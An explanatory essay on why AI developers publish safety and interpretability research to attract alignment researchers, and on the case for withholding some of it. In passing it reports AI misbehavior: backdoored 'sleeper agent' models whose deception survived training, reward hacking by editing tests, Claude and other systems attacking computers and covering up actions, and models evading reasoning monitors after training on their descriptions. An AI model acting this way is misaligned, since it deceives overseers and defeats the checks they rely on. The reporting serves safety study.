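# Publishing safety and interpretability research as a way to attract alignment researchers

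## What safety teams publish, where it appears and why researchers want it public

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They keep most of their technical work secret but publish a good deal of research on their models' safety, inner workings and behavior.

AI companies publish safety research partly to recruit alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. These researchers often want their results to be public so that others can check and use them, so a company that lets them publish may appeal to them more than a secretive rival. People in the field disagree about how many researchers this sways, whether it affects what companies choose to publish, and whether it does harm by drawing safety-minded people into firms that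 speed up AI development.

### The kinds of research

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on finding out when they do not. Alignment research is its central part. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a somewhat wider definition that covers technical work toward systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident, including work on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A well-known example of safety research is the "Sleeper Agents" study of January 2024, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists among its papers. The researchers trained language models to act maliciously in secret, then tested whether alignment training would remove the behavior, and found that some of the deception survived.

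Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and how this produces its behavior. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. Nobody wrote the procedure that the model follows, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to reverse engineering an unknown and possibly unsafe computer program. A recent paper, from July 2026, found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper appears in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the research site's feed.

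Model-behavior researchers study the same systems from outside, looking at what values and traits a model shows across many situations and how training produces them. Companies usually treat this work as part of alignment. Anthropic's alignment team, for example, is responsible for developing Claude's "persona". In October 2025 the company's researchers published a test of model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. They generated more than 300,000 queries that forced a choice between values, then ran these queries on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each model prioritized values differently, and the researchers found thousands of places where a specification contradicted itself or left the answer unclear.

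Capabilities research is meant to make models more capable, faster, or cheaper to train and run. The scaling laws of 2019 are a clear example. Several people who later founded Anthropic showed that models improve predictably with more size and training data, and they published this result, which helped justify building GPT-3. By 2023, Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, on the grounds that it did not want to speed up capabilities progress.

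Its competitors also became less open, at least partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report in which a Google DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that the number of public AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, but attributes part of that fall to the lab's shift from pure research to building Gemini.

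Some research fits both descriptions. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model on those judgments to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the first model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made models far more useful. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on what companies leave unpublished, links RLHF to the commercial chatbot, and the chatbot to more money for capabilities research. Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, but says it was, because much of its own later safety work would have been impossible without it. This shows that RLHF helped safety, which few of the doubters would deny,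 but not how much it helped everything else.

The ambiguity matters because much published work is near the border. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 and assigned each to a single category. The largest category was improving human feedback, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research, so a promise to publish one and withhold the other leaves much to the judgment of whoever classifies the papers.

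### The outlets

Anthropic's interpretability team runs its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its members would once have submitted their articles to Distill, an online journal known for interactive diagrams. They explain on the site that they built it because Distill went on hiatus. The first long paper there, Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, came out in December 2021. The team also posts short notes, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

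The company's alignment researchers copied the idea for their own blog, where they post notes and early findings that they do not think warrant a full publication. They added 19 entries from January to July 2026. OpenAI followed with its Alignment Research Blog. Its opening post, *Hello World*, describes the blog as a lab notebook for work that is too early, too narrow or changing too quickly for a proper paper. In *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*, an OpenAI researcher recalls arriving to find more safety research than expected and nowhere to put it. Much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the staff did not use LessWrong, the discussion site where many alignment researchers post. Both teams also mention on their blogs that they are hiring.

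Google DeepMind's safety team has published most of its informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research, and has summarized its papers on a company blog. In 2026 it added a Substack newsletter. In the discussion under OpenAI's announcement, a member of the DeepMind team doubted that readers gain much from a separate company website, and argued that such a site mainly improves the company's reputation by attaching its brand to the research. The person who had suggested one for Google DeepMind was persuaded and withdrew the suggestion.

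None of these outlets uses formal peer review, and neither does arXiv, the free archive where most machine-learning papers first appear. Its moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, do use peer review. They send each submission to several outside reviewers and reject most papers. The same work can appear as a blog summary, then an arXiv paper and finally a conference paper, so a reader can't reliably tell from the outlet how much it has been checked.

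Authors get credit by name nearly everywhere, including in informal outlets. Individual items in Anthropic's Circuits Updates carry their writers' names, and Google DeepMind's researchers use symbols in their Alignment Forum posts to distinguish primary contributors from advisers. Other researchers cite this material much as they would a journal article. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire tested one of Anthropic's methods, names all 27 of the original paper's authors in its reference list and gives the Transformer Circuits Thread as the place of publication.

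Automated measures of credit work less well. OpenAlex, a large open database of papers and citations, leaves out work that appears only on company websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in it and had to collect them from the company's website. A university administrator who relies on a database may therefore miss a paper on the Thread, even though specialists will know who wrote it.

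### How a paper gets out

Publication review is a company's internal process for approving, changing, delaying or refusing a paper or post. The details differ between companies and have changed over the years, but the steps are broadly similar. Researchers write a draft and show it to colleagues. A manager or research lead decides whether the result is sound and worth the time needed to finish the paper. Lawyers look for trade secrets, data that belongs to someone else and statements that could cause trouble in court. Security staff ask whether the paper would help an attacker or let a competitor work out how the company builds its models. Communications staff consider how journalists and customers will read it, and whether it will come out in the same week as a product launch.

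The company may then approve the paper as written, embargo it for a fixed period, ask for redactions, or refuse to publish it. Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Redactions remove sensitive details, such as model size or training data, but keep the result.

Companies sometimes request changes for reasons other than secrecy. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in 2020 that a Google paper on language learning had mentioned mistakes made by Google Translate. According to their source, company reviewers asked for softer wording. In the published version, the researchers write that they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they reviewed and fixed "inaccurate translations". Readers can still infer that Google Translate made the mistakes, but only by connecting the two sentences.

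Many results never reach a reviewer. Writing a publishable paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next experiment, and Delaney and colleagues list reluctance to do the writing among the reasons safety work stays private. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a similar account from a lead researcher at Anthropic, who said that staff are generally very free to publish, but that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the effort of writing it up. When a result is missing from the public record, outsiders usually cannot tell whether publication was refused or nobody had time to write the paper.

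Even people who dislike publication review tend to accept that companies should have some. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage complains that reviewers examined the company's output from so many angles that publishing on important topics had become hard. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, and still thinks some limits are reasonable for a company. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside testers of their models may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

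### What the author gets from it

The most practical benefit for researchers is that public papers give future employers evidence of their skill. A researcher who spends four years on confidential work leaves with a job title and a reference, and the next employer has to take the rest on trust. Published papers stay on a researcher's record after a job change, and a hiring committee can judge them without the former employer's permission. ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas*, a catalogue page for a security researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, lists 47 publications with their co-authors, including several at the main 2025 conferences.

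Citations are the usual measure of how much attention a paper gets, and company papers receive many. For January 2020 to March 2025, Strauss and colleagues count an average of 131 citations for each Anthropic paper on generative AI and 278 for each OpenAI paper, compared with 22 for papers from six leading American universities. OpenAI's figure appears to leave out its best-known paper on human feedback, which alone has some 13,000 citations. Differences in quality explain at most part of the gap, because these companies publish few papers and choose which ones, and studies of famous models attract more attention than studies of obscure ones. Whatever its cause, the attention is still valuable to a researcher deciding where to work.

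Publication also brings criticism from people whom the company does not pay. The first post on OpenAI's new blog discussed research into developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own more capable successors. The same day, a reader objected that a safety team should be asking whether anyone can do this safely at all. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have covered the point, and the team added a footnote linking to an earlier statement about it, but the criticism did not change any research plans. Goodfire's replication is a more serious case, because outsiders tested a published method on a mechanism they already understood, a check that Anthropic's own reviewers could not provide.

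For researchers concerned mainly with the danger from AI, the strongest reason to publish may be that other companies can use the work. A safety technique that stays inside one company does not make other companies' models safer. In 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* committed the company to sharing its alignment research when safe, so that every developer could use the best techniques. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, likewise argues that safety should not be a competitive advantage and that research on security flaws should be open by default.

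This kind of reuse happens even between direct rivals. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models and look for bad behavior. Google DeepMind's safety team then built its own auditing system, Gram, on top of it, so Petri's developers can point to a competitor that relies on their work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Gram differs from Petri by focusing on whether a model is inclined to commit sabotage, making the test situations more realistic and trying to find the cause when a model misbehaves.

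Safety staff who build protections into products have less published work to show. Carlini notes that every company needs people to apply known good practices to its product, and that this is not a publishing job. The share of safety staff doing this work may be growing. Shah and Farquhar report that their team now focuses more on getting its methods into production than it did two years earlier.

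## The case for publishing: how developers use research to recruit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most direct claim that published research helps an AI company hire. He was describing a decision from the company's first years in a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic had co-founder Chris Olah and one of its early teams work on interpretability and share the results publicly. Amodei said the company pursued this research to make models safer, and that after three or four years it still had no commercial use apart from a few early trials.

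Amodei said interpretability research is also "often a draw" for people who join Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic instead. He said those companies soon form interpretability teams too. Some rivals do this because the research has inspired them, and others because they do not want to look less responsible than a competitor.

Amodei acknowledged that this copying takes away Anthropic's advantage, so the company has to find another practice that its rivals have not adopted. He still welcomes the copying because it increases safety research across the industry. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which one company sets an example and its competitors are pressured to follow.

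In that interview Amodei credited the subject of the research, and crediting its publication requires a further inference. Someone who wants to study the insides of language models might join a secretive team if she had heard of it and believed it was doing serious work. Outsiders usually learn about a team and judge its work through its papers. Amodei's remark does not show whether the same person would have refused a secretive employer.

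In July 2025, Amodei put more emphasis on the benefit to everyone. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that Anthropic releases all its safety work openly because it is a public good. He added that the company lets others copy its interpretability research even though it has sometimes seen commercial advantages in it. Eight months earlier he had said the research had "no commercial application", so Anthropic now gives up more by sharing it.

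Amodei also described how rivals can copy a practice without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the protections it will adopt as its models become more dangerous. He said people inside other companies already wanted such a policy and could now tell their leaders that Anthropic had one. An interpretability researcher at a rival can presumably use Anthropic's papers in the same way when asking for a larger team.

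### How a paper recruits

Anyone can read these papers for free, including people who will never work for the company that paid for them. The three developers' hiring material helps explain how publishing can still attract researchers to a particular employer.

A published safety paper gives candidates evidence they can check that a company takes safety seriously. Any AI company can tell applicants that it cares about safety, and Amodei came to distrust such talk. He told Kantrowitz that companies where he had previously worked had a story about their good intentions that they often used for recruiting but did not mean. (Kantrowitz took him to be talking about OpenAI.) To produce a substantial safety paper, a company has to pay researchers, give them computing power and let them publish. Candidates can see from the paper which questions the team works on and what access to models it has.

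Google DeepMind used its publications to recruit in a hiring post from early 2025. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, responded to a common worry that Google's bureaucracy stifles research. He referred applicants to an overview of about a year and a half of the team's work and invited them to compare it with other companies' output. He roughly estimated that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of papers on the safety of very advanced AI in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had produced fewer. Because Anthropic probably had the larger team, he inferred that his own researchers were more productive per person.

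Shah called this a "very dumb baseline" and noted that it omits the quality of the papers and all the work that companies keep private. The private work matters more to a candidate who wants to publish. A long list of papers is good evidence that a team is sometimes allowed to publish, but a company that blocked half its drafts could have as long a list as one that approved them all.

Publications also help people decide whether they would fit in on a team. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe how they think their team differs from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. For example, they say the team concentrates on much more capable future systems and prefers settling factual disagreements to advocacy. They illustrate this with their work on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Training a model on its chain of thought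 might teach it to hide what it is doing. The team chose to study when such training is and isn't risky rather than build demonstrations of it going wrong.

Farquhar and Shah say they describe the team's approach mainly to select candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about it. They want a researcher who thinks the world urgently needs alarming demonstrations to learn from the description that she would probably be happier elsewhere. They also concede that the approach has costs, including having been late to some useful work on present-day models. An employer can't easily tell from a CV whether someone shares the team's aims, so it gains a good deal if applicants sort themselves beforehand.

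Some readers learn the methods as well as deciding whether to apply. A recent example involves the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic's interpretability team for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how small changes at one point in a network affect later points, and the lens averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. Some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. To fix this, Kola Ayonrinde led a project in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers. The new version sorts the model's internal activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and in practice mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also includes an improvement from another modified lens that had appeared on LessWrong.

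Anthropic summarized the project in October 2026 and released the code and an interactive demonstration on Qwen, a model anyone can download. People outside the company can therefore practice the technique without access to Claude, and Anthropic has less to teach any of them who later join its interpretability team.

Google DeepMind trains outsiders more directly. In early 2025, about ten members of Shah's team were doing substantial mentoring outside the company. Over the previous year they had supervised around 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of externally advised work in the two years to July 2026. The team has also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the inside of Google's open Gemma 3 models. Google gets only part of the benefit, though. Farquhar and Shah say they are pleased that many of the people they advised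 now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as at Google DeepMind.

Companies also do not require this kind of preparation from everyone. In 2025 Shah told applicants that they did not need to have read hundreds of blog posts about alignment or to have a plan for solving it. Published methods probably shorten the training of specialists more than they widen the pool of people who could do the job.

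### Whether rivals follow

The last part of Amodei's account, that competitors respond to losing recruits by building their own teams, is the hardest to confirm. Interpretability research predates Anthropic, whose adverts cite earlier projects that members of its team did at OpenAI, such as the original circuits work and Multimodal Neurons. In August 2022, eight months after the first long paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "currently underinvested" in interpretability and invited specialists to apply. Competition from Anthropic could explain this, but so could the departure of OpenAI's own interpretability researchers to found Anthropic, which would have left a gap even if Anthropic had published nothing.

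Google DeepMind is better evidence that companies take up each other's research, whatever their initial reasons. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand, which Anthropic had used in two of its best-known papers. Shah and Farquhar report that their team tried the method on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort to other topics. When Google DeepMind advertised for a new applied interpretability subteam, its researchers told candidates that they were fairly pessimistic about the versions of the method studied so far. This kind of copying is especially useful to the field because a competitor with its own large models tested a popular technique and published the disappointing results.

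OpenAI also spent part of 2026 in talks to acquire or partner with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Interpretability researchers are in demand at several companies, but Amodei is the only source for the claim that Anthropic's recruits set off that demand by explaining their choice to other employers.

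Amodei's own writing shows that he wants other companies to compete with Anthropic on interpretability. In an April 2025 essay, he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and suggested that any competitor worried by Anthropic's plans to sell interpretability should invest more too. He also appealed to academics and to scientists from other fields, especially neuroscientists, who can collect data much more easily from artificial networks than from brains. In the next sentence, he told readers about open positions on Anthropic's interpretability team.

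### What the job adverts offer

Anthropic uses papers heavily in its job adverts. In its advert for *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, online in January 2026, the company lists six of the team's notable publications and several that members wrote before they joined. It also links to a blog post on how to prepare for the role. It asks for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some previous work on interpretability, and tells applicants that the easiest way to understand its research directions is to read its recent research.

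The team's advert for a research manager has much the same reading list, although there was no vacancy. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* directs enthusiastic readers to the scientist and engineer jobs instead. The manager's duties include running the team's recruiting, from finding candidates to persuading them to accept. Anthropic's advert for alignment researchers, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, points to the alignment team's blog for an overview of its work.

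The three adverts include public communication as part of the work, but none contains a promise about publishing. Interpretability scientists help communicate results "internally and publicly", and Anthropic hopes that they enjoy writing up results even when an experiment finds nothing. Alignment researchers contribute to papers, blog posts and talks. A company that planned to keep all its safety research secret would be unlikely to describe the jobs this way. But applicants can't learn from the adverts who approves a paper, how long approval takes, or what happens if approval is refused. Publication latitude (how freely a team may publish) depends on these things, and a careful candidate would have to ask about them at interview.

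The appeal of publishing is also hard to separate from the other attractions of the advertised jobs. The interpretability scientist earns $315,000 to $560,000 a year before equity and gets to study a leading model from the inside, with colleagues whose papers she may have been reading for years. Some researchers have singled out publication, as Nicholas Carlini did when he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, but most people who accept such a job never explain in public which part of the offer persuaded them.

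OpenAI has included hiring notices in posts about its research. The first post on its Alignment Research Blog, in December 2025, ends with a postscript announcing that its Alignment and Safety Systems teams are hiring. In a 2022 post on alignment research, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu recruited at greater length. After describing the company's methods, they listed the weaknesses of their approach, where they admitted to neglecting interpretability and asked specialists in it to apply. They closed with a second appeal, for research engineers and scientists. An admitted gap in a company's program may attract ambitious researchers more than a finished success, because it leaves them more to do.

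That post also contains OpenAI's commitment to share its alignment research "when it's safe to do so", the closest thing to a public promise in any of this material. But the commitment is to the wider field and gives individual employees no right to publish. It also doesn't specify which results would be unsafe or who would decide, so a researcher whose paper was refused on safety grounds would have had little hope of using it to appeal.

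Google DeepMind paired its most recent hiring post with a summary of the team's research. Shah and Farquhar end the July 2026 summary by referring interested readers to a "companion post" about open roles, and the hiring post refers readers back to the summary for a better sense of what the team does in practice. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that some of the work is missing from the summary. Most of the team's effort on using weaker overseers to supervise stronger AI systems goes into experiments with debate between models, which it has not yet published, and most of its work on developing protections against severe risks is also unpublished.

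The hiring post makes no promise about publishing either. Farquhar and Shah do encourage team members who value it to advise projects outside the company. They often have ideas that gain little from being pursued inside a frontier developer, and think it can be better for outsiders to take them on. Advising could partly satisfy someone who wants public work to show for their time, but it would do little for a researcher whose best results depend on confidential access to Gemini.

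### The other reasons companies give

Developers see recruitment as only one benefit of publishing, and most of their official statements put another first. In 2022, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI argued that alignment might be so difficult that it would take all of humanity working together. Sharing results, they said, would spread good techniques to other developers and let outsiders see how well OpenAI's own techniques worked. They reported, for example, that OpenAI's most aligned models still failed to follow some simple instructions, were not always truthful and sometimes gave biased or toxic answers. Google DeepMind's safety team had a similar but more modest aim for its 2024 research summary, which it hoped would help others build on its work and see how their own fitted in.

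A second motive for publishing is to get criticism. OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that they wanted to share promising ideas early and get feedback, because open discussion tests and improves scientific work. Early feedback can keep a team from spending months on a mistake, which benefits the company even if nobody else uses the result.

Companies also publish to influence rules. Google's Frontier Safety Framework publicly describes the protections its models will need as they develop dangerous abilities. In the 2025 hiring post, Shah explained that preparing protections lets Google discuss them in the framework, which can then shape what governments and other developers expect. Farquhar and Shah add that the team tries to anticipate what regulation will require and do the technical groundwork. One result is a method for measuring AI progress over several years, whose measurements would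 be of little use to a regulator if the method were secret. The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capability Index on this method.

This motive is hard to separate from recruitment, because Google DeepMind uses it to recruit. In both hiring posts, the team gives influence on policy as a reason to join and argues that an action by Google usually has more effect than the same action by another AI company. A candidate persuaded by this is attracted to publication mainly for what it might accomplish, and would probably care less about how many papers she publishes.

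A newer reason is the need to explain accidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts significant effort into finding out why, and Lindsey says these cases also require clear public communication about their causes. More generally, the team has shifted from the long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. New recruits would therefore do less of the patient basic research that Amodei described as a draw in 2024, though some applicants may find the urgent work more appealing.

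Reputation is another motive, though companies are slower to mention it as their own. Amodei attributed it to his rivals when he told Fridman that no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor. In the discussion under OpenAI's announcement of its blog, the Google DeepMind researcher who questioned the value of company research websites also said that a company's brand can bring research more readers whether the research is good or bad. The researcher considered this a drawback when the work is informal. Google DeepMind's safety team still started its newsletter the following year, and published the paired summary and hiring post there.

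Shah has also answered the stronger suspicion that AI companies invest in safety for appearances, either to discourage regulation or to attract idealistic staff and donors. He said in 2025 that DeepMind's founders were already interested in the safety of advanced AI in 2010, when being associated with the subject hurt one's prospects, and that the company has had a safety team since 2016. This is a reasonable defense of the founders' sincerity, but weaker evidence about why Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, approves safety papers today, when a good reputation for safety helps with both regulators and recruits.

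## The case for withholding, and ways to publish only part

A safety paper that attracts applicants to a company is also available to its competitors, to people trying to get around its safeguards, and to anyone collecting web text to train future models. For many papers, the harm from this wider access is probably close to zero, so the case for withholding applies only to the others.

### What rivals and attackers can take from a paper

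The commercial objection is that many safety fixes also make a better product. Fixes for reward hacking are probably the clearest example. A model that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to edit the tests, or to write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Safety researchers worry that such a model might also game human supervision, while customers object because the code doesn't work. A company that publishes a reliable fix therefore helps its competitors improve their coding products without doing the research themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists such fixes among the results that a company might be tempted to keep private, though it presents this as a plausible incentive and documents no actual case.

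Interpretability once looked like an exception because nobody was making money from it. In April 2025, however, Amodei announced in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to use the research commercially to create "a unique advantage". He expected this to work best in industries that value explanations highly. Some laws require lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, which rules out a model that nobody can explain. Businesses also avoid using AI for other high-stakes work because they can't set firm limits on its mistakes. A company that could explain its models might sell to all these customers, but it would lose some of its lead each time it published a method its rivals could use. Amodei seems to accept that, since he urged the same rivals to catch up, but Anthropic's investors might object.

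The commercial argument also has a less selfish version, which is that less careful companies may overtake the most careful one if it gives away its advantages. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) includes an opinion from the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who granted that helping more cautious developers compete "seems good". This argument is difficult to apply because every company can believe it is the careful one.

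Security objections apply to fewer papers but are harder to answer. A detailed description of how to bypass the safeguards of a model already in public use would help attackers do it. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts secrecy in such cases, even though it mainly argues that companies share too little. Descriptions of internal tools carry a similar risk. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. A paper specifying exactly which signals a working monitor detects would make it easier to design an attack that avoids them.

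Researchers can also unintentionally reveal how a company builds its models. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the self-driving car industry about sharing crash data. Some feared that the data would expose the design of their machine-learning systems, and thought even the way a company stored and labeled its data was a clue. An interpretability paper could easily reveal more than a crash record, because it describes the inside of the model.

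### The cost to everyone else

A company might accept all these losses for the sake of safety or hiring. The third harm falls on the public, so the company can't accept it on everyone's behalf in the same way.

Part of this downside comes from training data, because developers train language models on web text that includes papers about language models. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, reports a 2026 finding that models trained on descriptions of monitors for their written reasoning evaded those monitors. Models that had learned how an evaluation worked also scored as safer on it. A company that publishes the design of its best safety test may therefore learn less from using that test on its next model.

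Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the related worry that training models on claims that AIs behave badly may make them more likely to do so. Turner suggests filtering such claims out of the training data. This would hold the field back much less than not publishing, but a company can only filter its own data, and no filter catches everything. The risk seems to be a good reason to withhold test questions and the details of monitors, but only a weak reason to withhold a paper's general findings. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly recommend keeping some safety evaluations in reserve, so that developers can't train their models to pass all of them.

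The other public harm from publishing is faster progress in capabilities. People who understand a system can usually improve it more easily. Hobbhahn and Chan describe several ways interpretability research could lead to this. A finding might itself make models better, it might give somebody else an idea, or the tools might help engineers test changes more quickly. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capabilities papers that took an idea from interpretability, both from the same piece of work at Anthropic.

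### Induction heads and the hungry hippos

A transformer uses components called attention heads to draw information from earlier text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. If a story has already mentioned Captain Okafor, the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to follow the next "Captain". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that this mechanism accounts for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

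By the end of that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, had designed a competitor to attention. They wanted one because attention compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this. They read the text in order and keep a running summary, called the state, which they update at each step:

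$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the new input, $x_i$ is the state, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ control how much of the old state and the new input to keep. The computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but these models had always been worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model must produce the symbol that followed the marker the first time. Associative recall is similar, but the model must remember several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the model should answer 2.

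Attention scored 100% on both the induction head and associative recall tasks. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the induction head task, where guessing would score 5%. They scored 86% and 78% on associative recall, but only 20.1% and 27.1% on a version with longer strings that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) reported in *H3*, their blog post about the work. The researchers concluded that the older models could not remember a symbol that followed a particular event or compare symbols across the string.

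They then built a layer, called H3, to supply both. Leaving out some details, it computes

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three versions of the input and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Suppose the string contains the pair "a 3". The inner state space model shifts its memory along by one place, so when the 3 arrives, the layer still has a record that the previous symbol was "a". Multiplying by this record lets the 3 through to the outer state space model, which stores it for the rest of the string. When "a" appears again, the final multiplication releases the 3 as the answer.

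The new layer, H3, scored 100% on the induction head task and 99.8% on associative recall. On a standard collection of web text, it reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of the same size and 24.0 for the better of the older state space models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A hybrid with two attention layers put back in scored 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

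Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's team at Anthropic with proposing tasks like these as the basis of in-context learning. They describe their own tasks as "inspired by" the team's paper and use its account of how attention solves the problem. In their conclusion, they write that the tasks motivated the design of H3. But they credit other people with most of H3's parts. The multiplications come from linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute, and the long-term memory comes from earlier work on state space models. Associative recall comes from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, which predates Anthropic.

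Published interpretability research helped inspire this architecture by giving its designers a goal. The Stanford-led team could have found associative recall without Anthropic, but Olsson's work gave it more reason to think that such a simple puzzle mattered for language. Hobbhahn and Chan say the team confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation.

It is less clear whether this did any harm. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 LessWrong post, presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, and added that a follow-up architecture, Hyena, drew on the same Anthropic paper. Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capabilities advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those had contributed to the best models. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. He also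 noted that very few capabilities ideas survive, so a run of harmless cases is weak evidence, and an idea that does survive could matter a great deal.

H3 has had more influence since then than Chan's reply suggests. Later in 2023, Tri Dao, one of its main authors, and Albert Gu released Mamba, a state space model that reused part of H3's design and again used induction heads as a test. Several companies have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Anthropic's share of the credit for these models is small and impossible to measure.

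Some people consider such improvements a point in the field's favor. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford website, defends interpretability partly on the grounds that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and calls for more methods that lead from analysis to better models. Anyone who fears faster AI progress could cite the same claim as an argument against publishing.

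Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the benefits and dangers of interpretability will grow together, because a tool that reveals more about a model should help both people trying to control it and people trying to improve it. If so, interpretability may have been harmless in its early years mainly because it was not yet very useful. A company that had published five minor results without incident would then have learned very little about the risk of publishing a major one.

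### The argument for publishing nothing

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, drew the most drastic conclusion from worries like these. Leake argues that building a superintelligence people can trust is much harder than building one of any kind, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. A result that is useful for both will therefore mostly help the larger group finish first. Leake concludes that a paper should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and thinks published research almost never does.

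Leake also argues that drawing attention to an idea spreads it further even if it is already public, and that one person's effect can be in the wrong direction even if it is tiny. Leake accepts that alignment researchers would make slower progress without publishing, but thinks finishing before capabilities researchers matters more than finishing quickly. Since no good system for private sharing exists, the post recommends that alignment researchers share their work only with people they trust, or keep it to themselves.

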